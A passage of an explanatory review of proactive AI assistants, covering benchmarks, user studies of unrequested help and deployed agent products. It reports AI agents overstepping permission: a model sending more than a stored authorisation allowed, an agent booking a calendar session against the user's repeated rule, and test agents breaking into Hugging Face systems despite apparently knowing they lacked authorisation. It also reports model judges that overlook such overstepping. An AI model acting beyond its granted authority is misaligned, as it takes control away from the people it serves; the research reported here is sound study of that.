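- Intervention depth is the share of tasks in which the agent prepared, suggested, executed or did nothing, as this user would have wanted.
- Judged trust, from 1 to 5, is a model judge's rating of how far the user would trust the agent.

They tested nine models with up to three kinds of agent software, making 23 combinations, and ran each combination 90 times.

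| Model and agent software | Task capability | Scheduling | Intervention depth | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 44.6 | 7.2% | 46.6% | 3.52 |
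| Qwen 3.5 2B, OpenClaw | 22.3 | 0% | 40.1% | 1.54 |

*Selected results from Oh and colleagues.*

Claude Opus 5 scored highest on all three measures, averaging 65.1 on task capability, 51.7% on scheduling and 52.4% on intervention depth across Claude Code and OpenClaw. Every other model averaged below 20% on scheduling. Moving Opus 5 from Claude Code to OpenClaw raised its scheduling score by 21 points and lowered its depth score by about 4.

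Across all combinations, agents attended to the urgent task in 44% of runs but explicitly postponed the other in only 11%, so the low scheduling scores don't mean that they usually chose the wrong task. An agent that reviews the purchase and never mentions the warranty scores zero. This rule is strict, but Jordan couldn't tell whether such an agent had postponed the warranty or forgotten it. Each scenario contains only one such conflict, so the scheduling scores come from ten decisions, repeated with different personas and runs.

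The main tests ran with the models' reasoning switched off. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex improved from 50.0 to 58.9 on task capability and from 10.0% to 17.2% on scheduling. Its depth score rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%, so recognising what to do and recognising how far to go seem to be partly separate abilities.

A low depth score can mean that an agent held back too much. When the user expected the agent to carry out a delegated task, agents made no valid attempt in 77% of cases, compared with 46% for Opus 5. Agents were also better at matching users who wanted to review everything than users who preferred to delegate.

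### Why model judges trusted agents that went to the wrong depth

Opus 5 chose the wrong intervention depth on almost half of its tasks, but the model judges gave it an average trust score of 4.25 out of 5. Thirty people who read similar logs for the same project were much less forgiving of a single mismatch.

Across runs, the judges' trust scores correlated more strongly with the agent's task capability (0.70) than with its intervention depth (0.23). Oh and colleagues conclude that the judges tolerate an agent that intervenes at the wrong depth and give more weight to competence. The results in the table fit this explanation. Qwen 3.5 2B matched the user's preferred depth only about 10 percentage points less often than Opus 5 with the same software, but its trust score was 2.6 points lower on a five-point scale.

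The questions the judges answered probably contributed. The judges rated understandability, technical competence, reliability, personal attachment and faith in the agent's future performance, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The instructions told the judges to respect exactly what the user had approved, but none of the five ratings is about permission. An agent that orders the right monitor without asking, and reports it clearly, can still seem competent and easy to understand. If a judge takes two points off for reliability alone, the average falls by only 0.4. Opus 5 scored highest on understandability (4.72) and competence (4.60).

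These results don't isolate the agents that overstepped, because the depth score doesn't distinguish too much initiative from too little. A judge might reasonably be lenient about an agent that asked for permission it didn't need before buying a cable.

Oh and colleagues used two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and averaged their scores. The two sets of scores ranked the 23 combinations in nearly the same order but differed in absolute level. Agents attended to the urgent task in 57% of runs according to Gemini, but in 31% according to Qwen.

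The two judge models, Qwen and Gemini, agreed 89.7% of the time on whether an agent had got the whole scheduling decision right. Random verdicts with the same shares of yes would agree 82% of the time, because both models' verdicts were mostly no. Qwen's verdict was yes in 12.5% of cases and Gemini's in 7.9%. Even perfect agreement between the two models would not show that their verdicts match people's.

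### Eight thousand responses and twenty human judges

Pei and colleagues had people judge the responses instead. Their HALO benchmark, from October 2026, has 50 fictional people in ten areas of everyday life, such as travel, health and household management. Each person has email, a calendar, chat, contacts and a wallet, plus a database and text files that hold background facts. Eight scenarios belong to each person, making 400 in total, with two for each of these kinds of need:

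- A dependency is something missing that a future activity requires.
- A blockage is an activity that has started and can't continue.
- A risk is a possible loss that hasn't happened yet.
- An opportunity is an optional benefit, with no harm if the person misses it.

A scenario unfolds over four to six events, such as an email, a calendar change and a payment. The researchers can stop it after any event and ask the agent what it would do. The agent may look through the records as many times as it likes, then it takes one action or none. Its choice falls into one of four levels:

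- At level 0, observation, it may read records but does nothing further.
- At level 1, attention, it notifies the person, flags an item or sets a reminder.
- At level 2, preparation, it drafts an email, event or payment without sending or making it.
- At level 3, execution, it sends a message, changes the calendar or pays.

HALO's levels don't match the depths in Proactivity-Gym. HALO ranks a draft above a reminder because a draft goes further towards carrying out the task, while Proactivity-Gym ranks private preparation below a suggestion to the user.

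Ten models each responded at two moments in every scenario, which gave 8,000 responses. Twenty trained annotators decided whether each response was acceptable. If they rejected an action, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. If they rejected a decision to do nothing, they recorded it as inaction.

### A reminder but not a purchase

Pei and colleagues use a calendar entry for a trip to illustrate the difference between noticing a need and having permission to meet it. The entry itself contains little information, so the agent has to check a database for the supplies the trip requires and a file for who may authorise purchases.

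Suppose it is Tuesday and the trip starts on Friday. The database shows that the traveller needs a plug adapter and doesn't have one, and a shop can deliver one in two days. According to the file, the traveller approves every purchase personally.

The evidence justifies a reminder that names the adapter and gives the last day to order it. A message that only says "prepare for your trip" would not be enough, because the traveller already knows about the trip. Drafting the payment would probably be acceptable too, since a draft commits nobody to anything. Paying for the adapter would go too far, even if the agent was sure the traveller needed it.

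Whether the same reminder is appropriate depends on when the agent gives it. It would be premature if the traveller were still deciding whether to go, and belated on Friday morning. An agent that looked only at the calendar could make any of these mistakes, because the facts that distinguish them are in the database, the file and the later events.

In one real case from the benchmark, a stored authorisation allowed the agent to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator judged the message excessive. Both models had retrieved the restriction, but Opus 5.5 did not follow it.

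### Too early and too much

| Model | Did nothing | Too early | Too late | Too little | Too much | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 10.5% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 10.9% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 21.4% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.6% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 27.6% | 6.1% | 4.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
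| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.4% | 25.4% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 23.9% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 18.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5% | 26.3% | 9.4% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.6% | 22.5% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 11.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 17.4% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

*Shares of each model's 800 responses, from Pei and colleagues. A response can have a timing error and an error of scope.*

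The annotators accepted 72.88% of responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 56.63% from the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They rejected 3,575 of the 8,000 responses. Of those, 2,188 (61.20% of rejections and 27% of all responses) were premature, excessive or both, which Pei and colleagues call over-proactivity. Over-proactivity accounted for more than half of the rejections for every kind of need and in every area of life, but for only six of the ten models.

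The two best models did nothing in about 30% of their responses, far more often than most of the other models. Of the 583 responses that the annotators accepted from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 182 were decisions to do nothing, which an F1 score would not have counted. The model ran nearly 17 commands on average to inspect the records before deciding to do nothing, so these decisions did not result from a failure to check.

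At the 623 moments where both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted 29 percentage points more often. It had 6 points more accepted actions but 21 points fewer accepted silences, so its overall acceptance was 15 points lower. Acting more often can also help. At the moments they shared, Qwen3.8 27B acted 27 points more often than the smaller, older Qwen3.5 9B, and its acceptance was 14 points higher. Restraint alone doesn't make a good assistant, since Qwen3.5 9B did nothing in a fifth of its responses and missed real needs in almost half of those cases.

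Models that acted at the right time still sometimes did too much or too little. Of the well-timed reminders and notifications that were rejected, 53% did too little, while 76% of the rejected well-timed executions did too much. In most cases where a model executed something excessive, another model's reminder or draft at the same moment was accepted, so a smaller step was available.

Reading the records seems to help. Annotators accepted 59% of level 1 responses when the agent had read something in the database or files, and 41% when it hadn't. Part of the difference arises because better models read more and some moments are easier. After adjusting for both, Pei and colleagues still find a difference of 9 percentage points. They didn't randomly assign agents to read or not, so this remains a correlation.

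### What the HALO percentages depend on

The 61.20% share of premature responses depends partly on how the scenarios were timed, so it doesn't show how often real assistants overstep. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, with instructions to include in each at least one moment when help would be premature and a later one when it would be too late. In a scenario with five events, an agent that sends a reminder after a randomly chosen event will be too early 60% of the time if help becomes useful after the fourth event, but 20% of the time if it becomes useful after the second.

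Every HALO scenario has a need developing in it, so the benchmark tests restraint shortly before and after help is useful, but not during the long stretches of everyday life when nothing needs attention. Pei and colleagues say that their scenarios don't show how often each need or failure occurs in real use.

Two human reviewers read each scenario, and both approved 214 of the 400 at first. A third reviewer settled some of the disagreements, and 111 scenarios went back for revision. The reviewers could catch an implausible story or a missing permission, but the range of situations still came from one model.

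One annotator judged all ten models' responses to a given scenario, and each response received only that one verdict. This makes the comparison between models fairer, because a strict annotator is strict with all of them. But it leaves no way to measure how often two annotators would disagree. The annotators also had broadly similar backgrounds, and an unrequested reminder that one person finds useful may annoy another. Differences of a point or two between models probably mean little, because a score based on 800 responses has a standard error of nearly 2 points from chance alone.

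HALO also scores each moment separately. The agent can message the traveller about the adapter, but the traveller can't reply, so the agent can't ask for permission and then buy it. The agent isn't penalised for sending a fifth reminder in one day either.

Replacing the annotators with a model would make a larger test cheaper, but the models in an early attempt were poor judges. Qwen3.5 9B matched 48.5% of 400 human verdicts. After training on 7,600 others, it matched 56% and a smaller version matched 54.75%. The annotators accepted 55% of all responses, so a judge that accepted everything would have done about as well. Training also made both models worse at recognising whether a response did too much or too little. Larger models might be better judges, but Pei and colleagues tested only these two.

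The judge in PROBE agreed with people 81% of the time, close to the 85% agreement between the two people. Its task was easier than that of HALO's judge because it compared an answer with a known solution. HALO has no such solution, so its judge has to decide whether the person would have wanted that help at that moment.

### What each score measures

| Benchmark | Where the need comes from | Moments for doing nothing | Timing | Scope |
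|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | A model invented it | None | Not scored | One correct action |
| ProAgentBench | Someone turned to an AI assistant | Half the test | Help needed now or not | Not scored |
| Proactivity-Gym | Researchers wrote it | Some tasks | One conflict per scenario | The user's stated policy |
| HALO | A model invented it | Before and after help is useful | Human verdict | Human verdict |

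*Based on *Beyond Reactivity*, Tang and colleagues, Oh and colleagues and Pei and colleagues.*

The same behaviour could score well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another. PROBE rewards an agent that always looks for something to fix, but that agent would lose points in HALO for doing so. An agent that asks before every purchase would do well with Proactivity-Gym's Reviewer but badly with its Operator.

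This helps explain why agents in HALO mostly failed by doing too much or acting too early, while agents in Proactivity-Gym often failed to carry out tasks that the user had delegated. In Proactivity-Gym, holding back is an error whenever the user has asked for action in advance. In HALO, the limits on what the agent may do are often in a file that it has to find. HALO also counts a single notification as an intervention, whereas in Proactivity-Gym an agent with permission to place an order has to complete it. A model that readily sends messages but hesitates to finish a job would do too much in HALO and too little in Proactivity-Gym.

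Agents also do too little at the end of a conversation. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested what 16 models said after a user had signalled that a task was finished. In one conversation, a user preparing equipment for an event says the plan is final and they will load the car after work. One reply wishes them a safe drive, while a better one suggests loading the projector stand and extension cord last because the user will need them first.

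A reply passed only if it added something useful tied to a detail the user had mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models passed less than 20% of the time. Qwen3.5-397B passed 72.9% of the tests at the start of conversations, where it had to infer a need from a single detail, but only 17.0% at the end. General ability predicted scores on these final replies rather poorly. The scores had an average correlation of 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, compared with at least 0.80 for the earlier parts of a conversation.

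These missed opportunities matter only if people want the extra help. Harfi and colleagues showed raters pairs of replies from the same model, one written normally and one written when the model could see the scoring criteria. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the reply written with the criteria in 80% of 144 comparisons. A suggestion at the end of a conversation interrupts nothing and takes a few seconds to ignore, so this preference may not extend to an assistant that interrupts someone's work.

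## Studies of people who receive unrequested help

The people who scored responses for the benchmarks were not doing their own work, so the help could not interrupt them. To see how people react to interruptions, researchers have put proactive assistants into code editors and a writing tool, in studies lasting from under an hour to a week.

### Suggestions in a chat panel

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students write Python for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one that also offered suggestions without being asked. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o. The tasks included extending a program for an online store and handling data with an unfamiliar software package.

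The proactive assistant read the student's code. When the student paused for five seconds, it offered three suggestions if at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or message. If the student ran the code and got an error, it offered help immediately. Each suggestion appeared as a single line, which the student could open, copy or delete.

Each student tried one of three versions. The second could also preview a change in the student's code. The third, a persistent version, waited only five seconds between offers, showed five suggestions at a time and had less guidance in its prompt.

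| Version | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% ± 5.8 | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% ± 5.1 | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% ± 5.0 | 47% |

*Compared with the ordinary chat assistant, from Chen and colleagues.*

All three versions raised output, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which raised it most. Students' preferences differed more clearly. They passed more tests with the persistent version, but fewer than half preferred it, and some called it distracting and annoying. The test results alone would give no reason to choose the version with a preview over the persistent one. In the kitchen study, students on one map also preferred the agent that scored lower.

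Students with the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than those with the basic version (9.5 compared with 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 compared with 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant. The two versions differed in three ways, so the frequency of the persistent version's offers may not be the only reason students disliked it.

The ordinary chat couldn't see the student's code, so the gains in output are hard to interpret. One student called the chat "pretty useless" because it had no information about the task. The proactive assistant's access to the code may have helped students as much as its offering help unprompted. A fairer comparison would include a chat that can read the code but responds only when asked.

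### A partner that edits the same file

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that comparison by using the same model and the same basic instructions throughout. Eighteen computer science students each built three small Python programs, with up to 30 minutes for each. The GPT-4-based agent acted as a pair programmer, so the student and the agent shared a task and could both write in the same file.

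The first version waited for a chat message or a comment in the code. The second could also send messages and edit the code without being asked. The third added signs of what the agent was doing, such as its own moving cursor, and let the student hold separate conversations about particular lines of code.

Six events could prompt the second and third versions to act:

- The student did nothing for 30 seconds.
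- The student finished a block of code.
- The student ran the program.
- The student pasted several lines.
- The student wrote a comment.
- The student kept some code selected for 15 seconds.

The model then decided whether to respond. If the student ignored an offer that followed a pause or a selection, the agent waited longer the next time.

| | Waits for requests | Acts unasked | Acts unasked, with visible cursor |
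|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take in each response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Disruption, from 1 to 7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Student's awareness of the agent's actions, from 1 to 7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| More a tool than a partner, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

*Averages from Pu and colleagues.*

Students completed 50 of the 54 tasks, in about 17 minutes on average. Unrequested help shortened each exchange, but task times did not differ significantly between the versions. With 18 students, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in speed.

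Pu and colleagues suggest that students took in unrequested help faster because it fitted what they were doing. The students may also have read it less carefully. One said that the generated code "looks very convincing", and the researchers noticed students were tempted to accept it and move on. The researchers also credit the visible cursor with reducing disruption, but the difference between 4.6 and 3.8 was not statistically significant.

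The agent made 398 unrequested interventions. Students engaged usefully with 53% of them, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Interventions were most often useful after a student pasted several lines (73%), wrote a comment (69%) or ran the program (67%). Students ignored about half of the messages that followed a finished block of code. In many of the messages sent at that point, the agent only acknowledged the work and asked whether the student needed anything else.

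Many of the disruptions happened because the agent misread students' intentions. It treated a long pause as a sign that the student might be stuck, but students said they were usually thinking something through and would rather ask for help if that failed. Some students selected code just to focus on it. One wrote comments as personal notes and didn't expect the agent to treat them as instructions.

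Still, the high share of useful interventions after comments suggests that the signal worked for many students. In terms of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, the agent used the same likelihoods for everyone, even though a comment is good evidence that some programmers want code and almost no evidence that others do.

Pu and colleagues report that 18 disruptions occurred while students were implementing planned functions, the most of any stage, and 4 occurred during debugging. But students also interacted with the agent most often while implementing. The published percentages imply about 5 disruptions per 100 interactions during implementation, 1.5 during debugging, and 11 across planning, analysing and reorganising code. These rates are rough because they include interactions that the student started. They suggest that debugging is a good time to help, but they don't show that writing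 code is the worst time.

Half of the students came to rely on the agent to write code, which they then reviewed. Some were happy to concentrate on the design, but six worried about relying on the agent too much and losing control. One said they felt less ownership the more the agent did, and others expected trouble maintaining code they didn't fully understand. The experiment couldn't test this, because each program was finished within half an hour and nobody had to change it later. Survey ratings of control did not differ significantly between the versions.

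In one exchange, the agent asked whether it or the student should write an import statement. The student offered to do it, but the agent replied that it would and wrote the line. The agent had nothing to infer, because the student had already answered its question. It failed to act on that answer, just as some of the coding agents in CooperBench failed to act on their partners' messages.

### The moment of interruption

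Professional developers working on their own projects have more to lose from an interruption than students doing an exercise. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers work. Fifteen developers used the editor for five days of ordinary work.

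The agent could step in just after a developer made a commit (recorded a finished set of changes in the project's history), after the developer sent the editor's AI an ambiguous request, or after the developer declined an edit that the AI had proposed. Each time, a small notice appeared, which the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

Developers opened 52% of the 155 notices that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request. Of the 39 notices that followed a declined edit, they opened 31% and dismissed 62%. Opening a notice means only that the developer looked at the suggestion. In the final survey, 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them.

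Kuo and colleagues conclude that agents should offer help at boundaries between tasks. The low figure for declined edits fits this advice, but ambiguous requests also come in the middle of a task, and the difference between 46% and 52% could easily be due to chance. The agent also offered different kinds of help at different moments. It offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help with something the developer had just refused, which one developer compared to advertising. To measure the effect of timing alone, researchers would have to offer the same review at different moments.

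*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a two-month study by Al Awad and colleagues that delayed code suggestions based on feedback. Developers' acceptance rate rose from 4.9% to 18.6%. The number of accepted suggestions may not have risen, since a system with the higher rate would get the same number by showing about a quarter as many suggestions. Developers would still have far fewer unwanted suggestions to look at in that case.

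The same paper cites estimates that developers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. If a proactive offer is that disruptive, interrupting someone who is fixing a bug with a suggestion that saves five minutes wastes more time than it saves. A small notice that the developer can ignore probably does less harm, but neither the experiment with students nor the field study measured recovery time.

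Developers in the field study also said the agent misread their intentions. In one case, it objected to repeated code that the program needed to work as intended. In another, it summarised a commit and presented the changes the developer had already made as its own suggestions. The agent had access to the changed lines, but often not to the reason for the change.

Kuo and colleagues suggest using developers' responses as rewards to train agents when to interrupt. But they found in their preparatory interviews that developers often rejected a suggestion because they had moved on to another task, not because they disapproved. An agent trained on those rejections could learn that nobody wants a certain kind of review, when developers would have welcomed the same review an hour later. Preferences also varied. One developer wanted the agent to move a failed request into the chat without asking,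 which most of the others would probably have found intrusive.

Like the students, the developers took in unrequested help faster than help they had asked for, at 45 seconds per suggestion compared with 101. But 42% of the requested suggestions were example code that the developer had to adapt, compared with 15% of the unrequested ones. Most of the rest were patches the developer could apply directly, so the unrequested suggestions may have taken less time because they were easier to use.

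Developers opened notices at fairly stable rates over the five days, while the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8. If the people who liked the feature least stopped using it first, the stable rates could hide a loss of interest. The fall could also reflect ordinary work schedules. Eight participants kept using the feature after the required five days. This is encouraging, but the participants had volunteered for the study and already used AI tools regularly.

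### Letting writers choose the conditions

A pause is even harder to interpret during writing, because the writer may be stuck, concentrating, or rereading the last paragraph. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes an editor that lets writers decide when help would be relevant. Sixteen employees of a large software company used it for a week and completed 66 writing sessions, including fiction, personal writing and technical documents.

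Each writer set up several "thought partners". For example, an evidence partner might have the job of strengthening claims, with instructions to step in when the writer pauses and the text needs an example. The process then runs as follows:

1. The writer stops for five seconds, finishes a sentence or selects some text.
2. A small, fast language model reads the draft, the writer's goal and the last 15 seconds of typing, and checks whether any partner's condition applies.
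3. If one does, a tag with the partner's name appears beside the text. It fades after 15 seconds if the writer ignores it.
4. If the writer clicks the tag, the partner describes what the writer seems to be doing, then asks a question.

In one example, the partner says that the writer is moving from general principles to elite tennis players, and asks how the writer might introduce an anecdote about a player's training. Because the partner states its interpretation first, the writer can notice a misreading before following the advice. The partner changes the draft only if the writer asks it to.

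Writers often ignored the tags to keep their flow. When they opened a suggestion, they used it to find ideas or check their own work. They found the help less intrusive because the tags were small and the partners asked questions instead of giving directions. Satisfaction averaged 8.16 out of 10 and rose by about a third of a point with each session. This suggests that people came to like the partners more as they got used to them, at least for a week.

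The study had no comparison version of the tool, so it can't show how much of the participants' satisfaction came from getting help unasked. Zhang, Davis and colleagues designed the study to explore how people would use such a tool, not to test whether they wrote better with it. All participants already used AI for writing at least weekly, and the researchers required each to complete at least four sessions, so their continued use doesn't show that they would have chosen to keep using the tool.

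If people choose the conditions, they can control the agent's guesses more easily, but they also have to foresee what they will need. A writer who doesn't realise an argument has a gap is unlikely to set up a partner to look for one.

### Problems that people do not ask about

The best case for proactive help is that people don't always ask for help they need. They may not know that anything is wrong, or may not know what to ask. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one student said they weren't sure what to ask the ordinary chat. Another said the proactive assistant suggested things they "didn't consider and didn't know to ask for", such as refactoring and correcting spelling errors.

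The suggestions that students formally accepted fit this explanation. Of these 69 suggestions, 18 concerned bugs that had not yet caused an error, 18 proposed new functions, one explained existing code, and one pointed to documentation. Students can ask about code they don't understand, but they can't ask about a bug they haven't noticed. They could also use suggestions without formally accepting them, so these 69 are only a small part of what they used.

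A developer in the field study followed a library's own guide and didn't notice that loading a file could fail until the agent pointed it out. Another said that safety suggestions had caught careless errors made while coding fast. Both could have asked an AI assistant at any time, but neither had seen a reason to.

People also neglect things they know they should do. In one type of task, students were instructed to write tests for their code, but only 13% did so with the ordinary chat, compared with 33% with a proactive assistant. The proactive assistant helped by reminding them, and even perfect answers to their questions could not have replaced that reminder.

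I find this argument more convincing than the claim that unrequested help saves time, although the evidence for it is mostly comments and small counts. The difference in tests written has the same weakness as the gains in output, because only the proactive assistant could read the code. A more direct experiment would put the same hidden bugs in everyone's code and count how many people found them with each kind of assistant. It could also test whether warnings need to interrupt developers, since many hidden bugs can wait until the code is committed.

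### Help prepared overnight

An agent can also avoid interrupting by doing the work later. Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals, all familiar with language models, to read 14 scenarios and say what they would accept from an agent. The participants judged written examples rather than using the agent themselves.

In one scenario, someone is finishing a job application before a deadline. The application needs eight points of an AI service's daily allowance, and ten remain. The agent could use six points now to write up the applicant's work history for a later application, but that would leave only four for the urgent one. Or it could wait until the applicant is asleep and the allowance has renewed, and have the text ready at seven the next morning.

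In the other two scenarios, an agent competed with the user for a research computer and for a laptop that was exporting a video. Across all three, participants would have accepted the immediate help in 26.7% of cases, although the work was correct. They would have accepted help prepared during inactive periods in 97.8% of cases, even when they had to correct it the next day. On average, they were willing to spend 20 minutes on corrections.

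The size of this gap depends a lot on the choices that participants faced. Accepting immediate help meant giving up something they needed for urgent work, while rejecting the flawed overnight version meant making the material from scratch. A milder comparison better isolates the effect of interruption. When immediate help required only ten minutes of review and the user could still meet the deadline, participants preferred the overnight version in 64.4% of cases. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that they could correct the agent partway through if it went in the wrong direction, which they couldn't do while asleep.

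### A calendar entry without permission

The same participants judged agents that did useful work but ignored the user's instructions about permission. In one example, a user takes a language class after work and keeps putting off revision. The user connects an agent to the class app and a calendar so that it can book 15-minute review sessions with reminders. On the first day, the user tells it to get confirmation before adding any session or reminder.

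On day 2, the agent finds a free slot for reviewing café phrases, asks first and books it once the user agrees. On day 3, the user repeats the rule. On day 4, the agent adds a session on asking for directions, from 19:30 to 19:45, with a reminder at 19:20, and tells the user only afterwards. The session matched the class and the slot was free, so the agent had read the user's need correctly and chosen a suitable time, but it did not have the authority to add the entry.

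Participants rated their trust in agents like this on days 2, 4 and 7. When an agent that had respected the user's wishes then went against them, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the work was correct. When an agent returned to the agreed behaviour, trust rose by 1.27 points. In the sequence where the agent behaved well, broke the rule and behaved well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, so they approved of it but still doubted what the agent would do next.

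The fall of 1.86 points reflects overstepping but also includes scenarios in which the agent asked for approval that the user had told it not to seek. One participant stopped trusting an agent after it did this twice. But another set of comparisons suggests that people mind unauthorised action more than needless requests for approval. Participants chose between an agent that followed the user's rule but left out a detail, such as the meaning of one phrase, and an agent that did complete work but broke the rule.

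When the user required approval, participants chose the agent that asked, despite its incomplete work, in 68.3% of comparisons. In nearly a third, they chose the agent that acted without approval but included a detail the other had missed. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, participants chose the agent that obeyed but did incomplete work in only 15.0% of comparisons. They were therefore more willing to accept an unnecessary question than an unauthorised action in exchange for more complete work.

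Participants based these judgments mainly on what the user in the scenario had asked for. When the agents' work was equally good, participants chose the one that followed the user's rule in 85.7% of cases where they would have wanted the same rule themselves, and in 90.6% of cases where they wouldn't have. Like HALO's annotators, they could judge help on someone else's behalf. They also reacted more strongly to a broken rule than the model judges in Proactivity-Gym did.

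Reading a log is different from having an agent in your own calendar. Participants see the rule twice in the log before the agent breaks it, and they answer questions about trust straight afterwards. A busy person might not notice the extra review session, or might be glad of it. They might also get tired of confirming every 15-minute entry and change the rule. But an unexpected reminder during dinner could annoy them more than reading about one in a questionnaire. The simulation also ends on day 7, so the ratings don't show whether a month of good behaviour would restore the lost point of trust.

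## What deployed agents show about misread intentions

Several companies now offer assistants that work between conversations, with access to people's mail, calendars and money. Accounts of their mistakes are useful evidence about proactive help, but misread intentions need to be separated from other errors, because an agent can exceed its permission without misreading what anyone wanted.

### How products start work unasked

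OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse to Pro subscribers in September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) argued that people who have to ask for everything are limited by what they know to ask for. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse*, the assistant did research each night based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and delivered the results as short summaries in the morning. Someone who had asked about an urban garden might find advice on which tomatoes to plant. Pulse could read Gmail and Google Calendar only if the user turned that on. A wrong guess did the user little harm, because it produced only an unwanted summary that disappeared after a day.

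OpenAI retired Pulse in 2026 and directed users to scheduled tasks instead, explaining that proactive help had proved most useful when it was personal, led to action and let the user steer. Under the definition in *Proactive Service Agents*, a task that runs at a preset time is not proactive. But OpenAI's example requests include one for daily suggestions based on past chats and emails, where the user sets the time and the assistant still has to guess what would be useful.

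Scheduled tasks run at most once an hour, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI explains in its help pages that tasks can also start in response to a new email from a particular sender, a message in a Slack channel, or activity on a proposed change to a software project on GitHub.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, regularly gives its model a turn to check for work, even when the user has written nothing. These checks, called heartbeats, happen every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for people who sign in through Anthropic. The user can write a short checklist for the agent to read each time. ClawHub's *Heartbeats*, a page for an add-on, quotes a default prompt that tells the agent to follow the checklist strictly and not to infer tasks from earlier chats. But the add-on encourages the agent to use its heartbeats "productively" instead of just reporting that nothing needs attention.

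The two instructions would produce quite different assistants. A 30-minute interval gives the agent 48 chances a day to act. If it acts unnecessarily on 2% of them, it will do so about once a day.

OpenAI's newest personal agents, called dots, combine these methods. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported their launch in September. A dot can follow a schedule and also look for useful updates before anyone asks. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes the limits on this unprompted research: the dot may read connected sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot send messages to other people, change content or control a browser. Users' custom rules can give the dot more or less freedom elsewhere but can't lift this restriction.

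Anthropic followed in October 2026 with a preview of Claude Duet, an agent for professionals and small businesses. It sends a morning briefing. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* reports that it also checks the user's accounts every few hours. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* lists the actions that need permission. A few actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even if the user approves them.

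| Product | What starts the work | Default limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (retired) | A nightly routine | Delivers research; access to mail and calendar is off |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | A set time, or an event such as a new email | The task may pause at an action that needs approval |
| OpenClaw heartbeat | A turn every 30 or 60 minutes | Messages go nowhere until the user picks a destination |
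| Dots | The agent's own search for updates, or a schedule | Unprompted research can only read and take notes |
| Claude Duet | A morning briefing, and checks every few hours | Asks before sending, paying, signing or deleting |

*Based on OpenAI, OpenClaw, Search Engine Journal, International Business Times and The Indian Express.*

OpenClaw's default setting controls whether the user hears from the agent, but doesn't restrict what the agent may do with its tools during a heartbeat. Dots are limited by default in the actions they can take, so a dot that misjudges what its user needs can waste effort on research but can't email anyone about it until it moves on to other work.

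### An inbox and a lost instruction

We can check whether a failure came from a misread intention by asking whether knowing exactly what the user wanted would have prevented it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* notes that some of the agents appeared to recognise that they weren't authorised and continued anyway. The agents were pursuing a test result rather than anticipating anyone's need, so we can learn little about proactive help from this case.

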